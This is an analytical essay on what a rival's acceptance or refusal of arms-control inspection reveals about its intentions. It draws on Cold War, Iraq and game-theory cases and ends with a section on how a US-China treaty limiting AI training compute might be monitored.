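The Soviet Union took a small first step toward accepting intrusive inspection in September 1986, when 35 governments meeting in Stockholm agreed on rules to make military activity in Europe more predictable. They would announce large exercises 42 days in advance and invite observers to the largest ones. A state that suspected a violation could send inspectors, and the other state could not refuse them. In a 1986 statement (Reagan Library), President Reagan noted that Moscow had never before accepted inspection of military activities on its territory in an East-West accord. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* emphasized that the right to inspect was automatic and extended deep into the Soviet Union.

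The chief American negotiator, Robert Barry, explained the inspection terms to Congress in a hearing published as the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986). A team of four could spend 48 hours examining a designated area from the ground, from the air or both. They would count troops and tanks, but the agreement did not require any state to reduce either. The inspectors would fly in the inspected state's aircraft, although Washington had wanted neutral planes.

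An opportunist could have accepted these terms. Four people in a Soviet aircraft were unlikely to uncover much that Moscow seriously wanted to hide, and a state that was not planning a surprise attack lost little by announcing its exercises. Lars-Erik Lundin, a former Swedish diplomat, considers the accord a breakthrough mainly in principle, because it allowed so few inspections. He also recalls that military establishments in several countries, not only the Soviet Union, resisted it.

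The terms are an imperfect guide to Soviet intentions, however. Shortly before the talks ended, The New York Times reported that Washington was prepared to accept Soviet aircraft. Barry told Congress that the leak had an immediate effect on the other side. Any negotiator who read that report would have held out for Soviet planes, whatever his government intended.

The decision looks riskier from inside the Soviet government. *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) reports that the General Staff, the defense ministry and the KGB all strongly opposed it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, repeatedly accused the Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, of "state treason" for supporting inspection. Mikhail Gorbachev overruled them. If the inspections had led to an embarrassing discovery or brought nothing in return, he would have had to answer to powerful enemies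 at home.

*Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021) argues that this kind of risk persuades foreign governments. Bowen studied nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States during the Cold War and found that American officials believed Soviet leaders who risked their own political position by going against groups such as the military. Stockholm was not one of his nine cases, but it fits the argument. However, a signal of this kind works only if the other side can see the risk. American officials knew that the Soviet military disliked inspectors, but they were not present when Akhromeyev talked about treason.

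### What American officials concluded

Reagan welcomed the accord but said Soviet compliance would be the important gauge of what was possible next. Barry told Congress that Soviet talk of openness went further than Soviet practice. Moscow had refused even to identify the divisions taking part in its exercises, though Western governments had routinely identified theirs since 1975. Senator Alfonse D'Amato, who chaired the hearing, questioned Soviet sincerity and doubted that anyone could count on the agreement being enforced.

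These were reasonable responses to a signal that an opportunist could easily send. Some officials in Reagan's first term had gone much further. According to Wheeler and colleagues, they believed Moscow complied with treaties only to hide its real cheating. In the terms of the earlier example, they thought nearly all opportunists would accept inspection and behave well in front of the inspectors, so they could learn almost nothing from a rival's acceptance.

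The Soviet Union also admitted private American scientists in the summer of 1986. Under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, seismologists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up stations near the Semipalatinsk nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had already suspended testing, so it gave up little at first. When it resumed testing in 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the explosions.

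Even so, the stations recorded how well the local rock carried seismic waves, which was the main uncertainty in the dispute over the size of Soviet tests. A government that had been testing above the 150-kiloton limit would have had good reason to keep American seismologists away. The Reagan administration still found in 1987 that the Soviet Union had probably violated the limit.

### Washington's second thoughts

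The INF Treaty required a larger step. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988), Gorbachev agreed in principle to on-site inspection of intermediate-range missiles at Reykjavik in October 1986, but Soviet negotiators were then reluctant to discuss details. In June 1987, Moscow accepted inspection of the sites where it made and stored the missiles.

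The United States had opened the INF talks by proposing inspections "anytime, anywhere". As late as March 1987, it was still asking for short-notice visits to any suspicious site, but it dropped that demand in August. Coe and Vaynman explain that American officials had decided they could not accept such inspections at their own sites. Soviet inspectors might have learned about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes, and some American experts who usually supported arms control worried about "Soviets crawling around our most sensitive production facilities". The CIA recommended no inspections at all.

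The timing suggests that Washington thought harder about the drawbacks of inspection once Moscow seemed likely to agree to it. That can't be the whole explanation, because Coe and Vaynman date the first American interest in more limited inspections to 1986. But the episode counts against the rule that a state refuses inspection because it is cheating. The United States backed away from its own inspection plan while intending to comply with the treaty, and few Americans would have accepted this as evidence of guilt.

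The two governments solved much of the problem by limiting what the inspectors could see. The Moscow Times (2012) describes the difficulty at the Votkinsk missile plant, which had made the banned SS-20 and also made the SS-25, a slightly larger missile that the treaty allowed. American inspectors had to be sure that no SS-20 was leaving the plant inside an SS-25. The United States devised a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the permitted missile's technical details. This arrangement would have been a serious obstacle to a Soviet government that wanted to keep making SS-20s at Votkinsk, but it exposed few secrets if production had stopped.

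### Why Gorbachev said yes

Scholars disagree about what the Soviet acceptance of inspection shows. Wheeler and colleagues think Gorbachev agreed to it because he had come to trust Reagan after meeting him in Geneva and Reykjavik. On this view, letting in foreign inspectors reveals a state's beliefs about the other side as well as its own intentions. Gorbachev must have thought the Americans were unlikely to exploit what they learned. The Reagan administration made Soviet concessions easier to defend in Moscow by deciding not to boast about them in public.

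Coe and Vaynman give a less personal explanation, in which Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals resisted inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence. The leaders also concluded that inspectors might embarrass the military but would hardly affect the balance of power. These accounts are compatible, since a leader is more likely to dismiss his generals' warnings if he doesn't expect an attack.

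An older objection is that Gorbachev had no choice, because the Soviet economy could not support the arms race. If an opportunist in the same position would also have let inspectors in, his acceptance is weak evidence of his aims. Wheeler and colleagues reply that Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, his main competitors for the leadership in 1985, would probably have continued the confrontation despite the weak economy. This is plausible, but nobody can check it. They concede that Gorbachev could hardly have won support for his policy if the country had been richer.

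The inspections were also only part of what Moscow offered. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, call the treaty "hugely unequal", although the Soviet leadership considered it in the national interest. Americans who trusted Gorbachev more after 1987 may have been responding as much to the missiles he gave up as to the inspections.

Accepting intrusive inspection did not show that the Soviet Union was complying with all its agreements. While American inspectors were starting work at Votkinsk, Moscow was still running its secret biological weapons program and had not admitted that SS-23 missiles were in Eastern Europe. A government can honestly give up one weapon while cheating on another. Acceptance also becomes weaker evidence of intent as leaders change, and the inspections may stop. RUSI's *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range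 Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute* notes that the treaty's on-site inspections ended in 2001, after which the two sides had to rely mainly on satellites.

### Iraq and the presidential palaces

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sent inspectors to check. Iraq had no real choice about accepting them, so its acceptance revealed little about its intent. It then hid parts of its nuclear program and most of its biological program for years. Inspectors learned the extent of the deception only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected because of a family quarrel.

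According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 and had no such weapons, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide. In 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing the weapons. Iraq had hidden its programs so well in the past that the lack of direct evidence did not reassure the agencies.

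Iraq was hiding the information that kept Saddam Hussein alive and in power. The United States was secretly helping his opponents to overthrow him. The CIA had placed people on inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to contain weapons work, so a thorough inspection had to include them, but he also lived there. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programs and protecting him. Anyone who investigated that office thoroughly enough to confirm that the programs had ended would also have learned how to get past his guards.

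Coe and Vaynman have good evidence that this fear shaped Iraqi behavior. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved palaces or the security office. A few American analysts suggested at the time that the regime might be protecting itself, but senior officials paid them little attention.

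Suppose an Iraq that still had the weapons would have obstructed inspectors 95 percent of the time. An official who started with a 50 percent estimate of guilt, and thought an innocent Iraq would obstruct inspectors only 10 percent of the time, should have raised that estimate to about 90 percent after seeing obstruction. If an innocent Iraq that feared a coup would have obstructed inspectors 80 percent of the time, the estimate should have risen only to about 54 percent. The official's mistake was in judging how an innocent government in Saddam's position would behave, even if the arithmetic was perfect.

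Coe and Vaynman believe that without this conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections and the war would not have happened. They may be right about the inspections, but they are too confident about the war. Iraq planned to restart its programs once sanctions ended, so inspectors would have had to stay indefinitely, and some American officials wanted Saddam gone for other reasons. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that inspectors could never have proved that Iraq had stopped its programs. Coe and Vaynman answer that the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, did so at modest cost. But the group could go nearly everywhere because the regime had fallen.

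Iraq also planned to resume the work, so calling it "innocent" is generous. Saddam was probably an opportunist who happened to have no forbidden weapons in 2003. His obstruction was weak evidence that he had weapons, even for someone who judged his long-term aims correctly.

### An attack on an innocent state

Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, built a model in which a state with no bomb refuses inspection, its enemy's spies correctly report that there is no bomb, and the enemy attacks anyway. Neither side behaves irrationally. The steps are as follows:

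1. The suspected state secretly decides whether to build a bomb. If it doesn't build one, it can open its facilities to prove this.
2. If it stays closed, the enemy receives an intelligence report that says "bomb" or "no bomb". Both sides know how accurate such reports are.
3. The enemy decides whether to attack. An attack destroys the bomb if there is one.

The suspected state knows how much it would suffer by opening its facilities, and the enemy does not. For a low-cost state, inspection is unpleasant but better than an attack. A high-cost state would rather be attacked than inspected, perhaps because its ruler would lose face with supporters and look weak to neighbors. These are the payoffs in the paper's example:

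| Outcome | Suspected state | Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb, no attack | 1 | 0 |
| Bomb, attack | 0 | 0.7 |
| No bomb, no attack | 0.15 | 1 |
| No bomb, attack | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| No bomb, facilities open | 0.135 if low-cost, below 0.05 if high-cost | 1 |

The enemy thinks the suspected state has a 90 percent chance of being high-cost, and its intelligence is right 80 percent of the time. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone, a low-cost state doesn't build a bomb and opens its facilities. Only high-cost states refuse, and they build a bomb about 82 percent of the time. If a state refuses, the enemy can therefore infer that a bomb is very likely before reading any intelligence.

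The enemy always attacks after a report of "bomb". One report in five is wrong, so a report of "no bomb" lowers the chance of a bomb only from 82 percent to about 53 percent. At that probability the enemy does equally well by attacking or waiting, and it attacks 37.5 percent of the time. If it never attacked after a "no bomb" report, high-cost states would always build the bomb and hope that the spies missed it.

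The enemy attacks a high-cost state that has not built a bomb half the time. In 20 percent of cases it attacks because the intelligence is wrong, and in another 30 percent it attacks even though the intelligence is right. The state could avoid the attack by opening its facilities, but for this state that would be worse.

Better intelligence can make a refusal weaker evidence of a bomb. If reports in the same example are right 90 percent of the time, the formulas in the paper imply that a suspected state builds a bomb only about 11 percent of the time, and that the enemy never attacks after a report of "no bomb". A low-cost state also stops opening its facilities, because it can rely on the enemy's spies to clear it most of the time. Since every state now refuses inspection, a refusal means only about an 11 percent chance of a bomb, compared with 82 percent under weaker intelligence. Jelnov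 and colleagues add that a suspected state might benefit from leaking accurate information to its enemy, which could be much less painful than a formal inspection.

Jelnov and colleagues apply the model to Saddam, who believed that an invasion would not remove him from power and that admitting weakness would encourage Iran and Israel. His refusal to accept inspection fits the model, but their most striking result does not describe what happened in 2003, because American intelligence did not correctly report that Iraq lacked the suspected weapons. They suggest only that the United States might have attacked even if its intelligence had been correct. The model also treats inspection as all or nothing, so it leaves out compromises like the sensor at Votkinsk.

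### Keeping an enemy guessing

In "Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation" (2008), the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström explored a different reason to refuse inspection. As Jelnov and colleagues summarize their model, a weak state faces a strong one that may be peaceful, aggressive or opportunistic. An opportunistic strong state attacks only if it thinks the weak state has no bomb. An unarmed weak state can therefore protect itself by keeping its facilities closed, so that the strong state can't be sure it is unarmed.

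In the model of Jelnov and colleagues, the enemy attacks to destroy a bomb, so a state without one is safer if the enemy knows it is unarmed. The same knowledge makes the state less safe in Baliga and Sjöström's model, where a bomb deters attack. Baliga and Sjöström also found that ambiguity makes a weak state less likely to build a bomb, because bluffing gives it some of the protection a bomb would. Jelnov and colleagues, however, found that less reliable intelligence never makes building less likely and often makes it more likely.

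Which model applies depends on whom the weak state fears most, and both may apply to Iraq. Saddam might have wanted Iran to believe that he had chemical weapons and the United States to believe that he did not, which would have been hard with inspectors reporting in public. Coe and Vaynman think postwar investigators exaggerated Iran's role. The pattern of obstruction supports them, since a ruler who mainly wanted to seem armed had no special reason to concentrate on keeping inspectors away from his palaces and bodyguards. But Saddam could have wanted both to deter Iran and to protect himself, and neither motive would mean that he had the weapons.

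Ambiguity protects a state that is bluffing about having a weapon, and inspection would end that protection by revealing that the state is unarmed. Pressure to accept inspection could therefore give the state a stronger reason to build a real weapon before inspectors arrive.

### When the answer is informative

Accepting intrusive inspection is good evidence of benign intent only if the rival could have refused without serious punishment, which Iraq could not do in 1991. The inspections also have to be able to expose the cheating the rival would be most likely to attempt, and the rival has to let them go ahead, because it is easy to promise access before inspectors ask to see something the rival would rather hide. By this standard, Soviet acceptance of inspections in the 1986 Stockholm agreement was weak evidence. The Soviet Union's agreement to permanent monitors at a missile plant was considerably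 better evidence, although only about the missiles the monitors could see.

Refusal is harder to interpret, because an innocent state can have many reasons to refuse. Suppose inspectors would learn so much about a country's defenses that only 40 percent of security-seekers and 30 percent of opportunists would admit them. A refusal should raise a government's estimate that the rival is an opportunist from 50 percent to only about 54 percent. If the government redesigns the inspections to protect those secrets, and 90 percent of security-seekers but still only 30 percent of opportunists would accept, a refusal should raise the estimate to about 88 percent. A government that wants to learn from the answer should therefore make the offer as safe as it can for an innocent rival. President Nixon must have expected Moscow to reject his demand for inspectors during SALT I, so he could learn almost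 nothing about Soviet intentions from making it.

What a rival refuses to let inspectors see can also help indicate its intent. A state that opens its missile plants but not its leader's private quarters gives less cause for suspicion than one that opens the quarters but not the plants. If a state says it is refusing access to protect a secret, but also rejects a sensor, a neutral inspector and every other arrangement that would protect that secret, its explanation becomes much less believable.

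Better inspection design cannot remove some fears. Iraq's leaders feared that the United States would use inspectors to help overthrow them, and the United States was in fact trying to overthrow them. An offer that was safer for them to accept would have had to include a believable promise to stop, which Washington did not want to make.

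## Whether people and governments revise their beliefs about a rival

An offer of inspection can reassure a government only if it is willing to change its mind. Formal models show that even an unbiased government should sometimes grow more suspicious of a rival that only wants security. Experiments and archives show that people differ greatly in which evidence they accept. American and British leaders, for example, paid surprisingly little attention to the kind of weapons counts that monitoring produces.

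### Suspicion without bias

Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) showed that even an unbiased state can conclude from a rival's build-up that the rival is aggressive. Scholars often blame this conclusion on psychological bias. In Kydd's model, each of two states is either greedy or a security-seeker, and each has imperfect intelligence about the other, which leaves some states trusting and others fearful. A state is therefore unsure what its rival wants and what its rival thinks of it.

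In one equilibrium of the model, only trusting security-seekers refrain from building weapons. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is greedy, a 50 percent chance that it is a fearful security-seeker and a 20 percent chance that it is a trusting one. If the rival builds weapons, the government can rule out the trusting type, so the chance that the rival is greedy rises to 30 in 80, or about 38 percent. That chance would fall to zero if the rival refrained.

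The increase is much larger if the government doesn't realize that others fear it. A government that is sure it looks harmless might put the same three chances at 30, 5 and 65 percent. After the rival's build-up, it should be about 86 percent sure that the rival is greedy. Its reasoning is valid, but it wrongly assumes that others don't fear it, a mistake Jervis attributed to leaders who think their peaceful aims are obvious.

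Kydd also found conditions in which fearful security-seekers hold back and reassure each other. Weak states and states that would suffer most from an arms race or a war are especially likely to do this. Strong states have less reason to hold back, even though their build-ups usually cause more alarm.

### When neither side knows what the other saw

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, study what happens when states learn about each other over many years. They define mistrust as a state's uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities, and misperception as imperfect observation of the rival's actions, such as a false alarm from a monitoring system. Misunderstanding is the state's uncertainty about what the rival has observed or how much the rival trusts it.

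In their simplest model, two states each choose a dovish or a hawkish action. A normal state gets 1 if both are dovish, g if it alone is hawkish, −l if it alone is dovish, and 0 if both are hawkish. Here g is less than 1 and l is positive. A "bad" state is always hawkish. Let μ be the chance that the rival is bad. If a normal rival would be dovish, a dovish action is worth (1 − μ) − μl and a hawkish one is worth (1 − μ)g. A normal state therefore chooses peace only if

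μ ≤ (1 − g)/(1 − g + l).

If g is 0.5 and l is 1, the limit is one-third. Suppose two normal states, A and B, face each other year after year, each starting with μ at 0.2. A false alarm raises A's estimate to 0.4, so A turns hawkish. B doesn't know about the alarm, so A's hostility looks unprovoked, and B's own estimate rises above one-third. From then on both behave as bad states would, so neither learns anything from the other's continued hostility.

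Acemoglu and Wolitzky use the term "spiral" for a long conflict that grows out of one misperception. They call a spiral that never ends a trap, and recurring spirals separated by long periods of peace a cycle. They disagree with Kydd about how common such conflicts are. In his one-shot model, tragic spirals between security-seekers are probably a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. In their model, which has many rounds, tragic conflict can remain quite likely even as the chance of a misperception approaches zero.

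If the chance of a serious false alarm is 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is about 40 percent. A false alarm is also more convincing when it comes from a more reliable monitoring system. Regularly telling the other side what the monitors have seen may therefore do more to prevent a spiral than better monitoring. The joint US-Soviet commission gave the two governments a place to do this, but the Americans were reluctant to explain which encrypted missile data they needed.

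Acemoglu and Wolitzky give Taiwan as a current example of misunderstanding. Most Americans thought a visit to the island by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, was consistent with the status quo, while China saw it as a significant escalation. At a security conference in 2022, the American and Chinese defense ministers each said their side's position had not changed.

### Who finds a concession reassuring

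In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) ran two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and found that costly signals drove opinions further apart. If people read costly signals as the models assume, a large concession should reassure the suspicious, but the people most likely to revise their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least. They attribute this to motivated skepticism, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's general outlook and dismiss evidence that doesn't.

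Some of this divergence could occur without bias. In the earlier example, a rival's acceptance of inspection lowered the estimated chance that it was an opportunist from 50 to 25 percent. The same evidence should lower a more suspicious person's estimate only from 95 to about 86 percent. Both people have reasoned correctly, yet the gap between their estimates has grown from 45 points to 61. However, a person who starts at 10 percent should also move only a little, to about 4 percent. The least suspicious Americans were the most likely to update, which is hard to explain without bias if they already trusted Iran but much easier if they were undecided.

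Politicians also interpret signals through their general outlook. In 2018, Kertzer, Keren Yarhi-Milo and Jonathan Renshon published an experiment on members of the Israeli parliament. Signals that used up a state's resources immediately and signals that would hurt the state if it later backed down both affected the politicians' judgments of its resolve. How credible a politician found these signals depended on foreign policy disposition, not on military or political experience. But resolve is willingness to stand firm, and a signal that a state will fight may be easier to believe than a signal that it won't attack.

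Political outlook is probably not the only obstacle. When Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's theory in the laboratory, players cooperated much less often than the theory implied, and their cooperation depended heavily on how much trust they had at the start.

### Imagining the rival's point of view

In a survey experiment in China and the United States, published in 2024, Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek found thinking consistent with the security dilemma in both publics, and more of it among the Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective, which is commonly proposed as a way to calm a spiral, significantly changed the policies people preferred, often toward escalation.

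An American who tries to take the Chinese government's perspective may picture a frightened government that restraint would calm, or one determined to push the United States out of Asia. Perspective-taking doesn't show which picture is accurate, so people may rely on what they already believe. In a monograph for the US military, Abbe (2026) also warns that using perspective-taking to correct misperception between the two countries carries risks.

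The evidence is mixed. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025) reanalyzed survey and experimental data from China and the United States and found that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation, although nationalism predicted hawkish views more consistently. In *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, Casler and Groves (2023) surveyed 6,292 people in three waves about agreements with China or India on climate change or nuclear nonproliferation. Asking people to take the other country's perspective modestly raised support for cooperation, but only among those with weak ties to a political party. Perspective-taking may therefore help more with an agreement already on offer than with a military confrontation.

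Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel experiments in the two countries in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted people to consider four things that scholars expect to reduce fear: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic interdependence, nuclear weapons, and the fact that the other side faces the same dilemma. None of the four easily reduced perceptions of threat. But a survey prompt offers much less reassurance than years of diplomacy, so these results are weak evidence about what sustained contact could do.

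### From the public to the cabinet room

Survey respondents don't decide whether to sign treaties, but leaders may react in similar ways. Kertzer reviewed 162 pairs of experimental treatments, each given to both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that political scientists overstate the differences between the two groups. A bigger problem with applying survey results to leaders is that most surveys question people one at a time, whereas leaders usually consult advisers.

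Groups may be even harder to persuade. In a large experiment published in October 2025, Carly Wayne, Mitsuru Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Marcus Holmes found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less in response to new information. Kertzer and three other colleagues also studied 2,685 foreign policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict the more hawks dominated the discussion, whatever the president's own disposition.

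How quickly a government must decide may also affect which of Jervis's two models it adopts. In "Shooting from the Hip", Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that the deterrence model comes from intuition, while careful thought tends to lead to diplomacy. They support this with a time-pressure experiment, a survey of thinking styles, the writings of American officials during the Cold War and a case study of Reagan. Their evolutionary explanation is speculative, but if they are right about time pressure, a government that must respond to an alarm within hours is more likely to treat its rival as an opportunist than a government that has weeks. *The Damocles Delusion* adds experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites and Cold War documents, all of which suggest that feeling powerful makes people rely on intuition and see more threats.

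### Three governments and their evidence

Archives can show how leaders judged a real rival, though only for a few leaders at a time. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) examines British views of Nazi Germany and American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 documents to see what evidence people cited for a rival's intentions and when their views changed. One theory predicted that they would rely on the rival's military capabilities, and another on its costly actions, such as invasions and treaties. Yarhi-Milo proposed that leaders select evidence that fits their expectations or is vivid, meaning concrete, personal and emotionally involving.

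Carter's advisers disagreed about Soviet intentions from early on. In 1978, the Soviet Union helped Ethiopia expel the Somali army. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, concluded that this was part of a larger design, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought Moscow was exploiting an opportunity. Carter wavered between the two views. That February, Brzezinski prepared a table for Carter that sorted Soviet behavior into benign, neutral and malignant. He did not mention the Soviet military build-up in it, even though mentioning it would have helped his case.

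Carter said the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 changed his opinion of Soviet goals more dramatically than anything else during his presidency. He also took it personally, because he thought he had reached an understanding with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, when they met in Vienna that June. Vance saw the invasion as an "aberration" with a mainly defensive motive and never changed his view. Carter withdrew SALT II from Senate consideration, although the invasion did not affect how well American satellites could count Soviet missiles.

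In Britain, Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler meant to overturn the status quo in Eastern Europe. Neville Chamberlain took much longer to reach this view, partly because he trusted his own impressions. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, he described him as "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". The German invasion of Czechoslovakia in March 1939 changed Chamberlain's mind because it was a large, hostile act and broke a promise Hitler had made to him.

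Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, said in advance what would change his mind. In July 1937 he wrote that he was disinclined to believe Germany had aggressive intentions toward Britain unless it went back on the 1935 naval agreement. It was sensible to use the treaty as a test of intent as well as a limit on ships. But the test depended on Britain's monitoring and its willingness to act on small breaches, and Germany was already building the *Bismarck* well above its declared tonnage.

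### Agencies that count weapons

The intelligence agencies in Yarhi-Milo's cases reasoned differently from the leaders they served. In their formal estimates, American agencies judged Soviet intentions mainly by Soviet military strength. Those that thought the Soviet Union was stronger also expected it to be more aggressive. British military chiefs likewise inferred Germany's plans from the pace of its rearmament. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, more than two years after it invaded Poland.

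Yarhi-Milo explains this by noting that agencies can track missiles and divisions over time, but nobody has a reliable way to tell what a foreign leader intends. Inferring intentions from military forces can become circular. American analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to forecast Soviet forces, then used those forecasts to infer Soviet intentions.

This difference between analysts and leaders matters for verification because inspectors and satellites mostly produce counts of weapons and forces. Analysts who judge intentions by these counts may gradually be reassured, but none of the leaders in the three cases treated military strength as the main evidence of a rival's aims. Years of clean inspection reports could therefore show a president that a rival is complying without changing his view of what it wants. Leaders also tend to think they know the rival better than the analysts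 do, and the analysts may agree. Stansfield Turner, Carter's CIA director, recalled that when he briefed the president, he had to remember that Carter had met Brezhnev and he himself had not.

### What changed Reagan's mind

At the end of 1985, Reagan still believed that Gorbachev was committed to traditional Soviet goals. In Moscow in May 1988, Reagan said that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to "another time, another era." Yarhi-Milo attributes the change to both Gorbachev's costly actions and his personal contact with Reagan.

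Reagan began to reconsider his view of Soviet intentions in 1987, when Gorbachev accepted the American proposal on intermediate-range missiles. In 1988, the start of the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and Gorbachev's proposals for domestic reform, including competitive elections by secret ballot and an independent judiciary, persuaded Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz to revise their views. American officials still thought Soviet forces were growing, so a fall in Soviet military strength can't explain the change.

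Reagan also gave weight to things that required little sacrifice from Moscow. He met Gorbachev at four summits and came to consider him a friend. He had given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and was impressed when some of them began to receive exit permits. Shultz similarly trusted Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze's private assurance in September 1987 that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan within a year.

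Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger saw the same public actions and was not persuaded. In 1990 he wrote that Gorbachev had given the United States exactly the missile treaty Reagan wanted, but that neither this nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its "long-term aggressive designs." Reagan was persuaded, even though his early views were closer to Weinberger's than to Shultz's. Yarhi-Milo suggests that Weinberger may have resisted evidence that contradicted his beliefs, that he had less contact with Soviet leaders, and that he gave more weight to Gorbachev's commitment to communism than to his actions. One case isn't enough to separate these explanations, and Weinberger was more hawkish than Reagan from the start.

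The intelligence agencies were also slower than Reagan to change their views. They described Gorbachev's initiatives as tactical throughout 1987 and 1988 and did not revise their estimates of Soviet objectives until mid-1989. Reagan and Shultz relied mostly on their own impressions. That worked well, but Chamberlain misjudged Hitler using much the same method. Reagan's instincts also complicate the argument that intuition favors deterrence, since they eventually led him to trust Gorbachev.

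In both the surveys and the archives, a person's existing outlook strongly affects how he or she reads a costly signal. Weinberger behaved much like the skeptical Americans in the Iran experiments, and Vance discounted threatening evidence in the same way. Reagan was an exception that a survey of average reactions could easily miss. He saw three years of concessions and had four long meetings with the Soviet leader, and no survey experiment has reproduced those conditions.

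## What monitoring of AI could detect, measured against each standard

Presidents who doubted a missile count could look back on years of monitoring. Nobody has yet monitored a treaty on AI, so a government considering one would have to judge how well monitoring would work mostly from design studies and simulations.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a good test case, in which the United States and China each agree to declare any AI training run above a set amount of computation before it starts, and to let the other side monitor it. Training is the stage in which developers build a model, and they measure a run's computation by its total number of arithmetic operations. An undeclared run above the threshold is a violation.

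This rule would give each government warning of what the other was building, without capping anyone's AI. AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access when they didn't match. Daley assumes both governments want to avoid surprises. But a government that expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly would have no reason to warn its rival.

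### What monitors would watch

Large training runs need thousands of specialized chips, buildings to house them, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. Only a few companies can make the chips. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to a registered data center, where records and sensors would show how the owner used them.

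Monitors could miss a violation in several ways. A government might have a secret data center, or hide a project in a known one and falsify the records. It might split a training run among several sites or companies so that no single part reaches the threshold. It might also find a more efficient training method and legally build an equally powerful model without crossing the threshold.

### Finding a hidden data center

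A treaty's limit on training compute largely determines how big a hidden data center would have to be to break it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Other proposals would ban runs only above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷.

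The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach three possible thresholds. Sizes are in H100-equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip). The times for the 10²⁴ threshold come from Scher and colleagues, whose figures imply about 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip, and the other times are scaled up from those.

| Chips | Power | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁶ | Time to 10²⁷ | Visibility if nobody hides it |
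|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | 3 hours | 12 days | 117 days | Mostly detectable |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | 28 hours | 117 days | 3 years | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | 12 days | 3 years | 32 years | Easy to confuse with other buildings |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | 117 days | 32 years | 320 years | No distinctive outside signs |

The last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten, who looked for the size at which each detection method stops working. Cooling equipment is the main clue in satellite images. A site with 10,000 chips needs cooling towers or large chiller plants that look out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-meter shipping container. In one test, an image classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The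 Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite imagery as one method among several.

These results assume that nobody is hiding the data center. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips would be difficult to build at the upper end of that range, but that nobody could rule it out. Electricity use is a clue, but Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough power for a site of 100,000 H100s, so a government might generate the power secretly.

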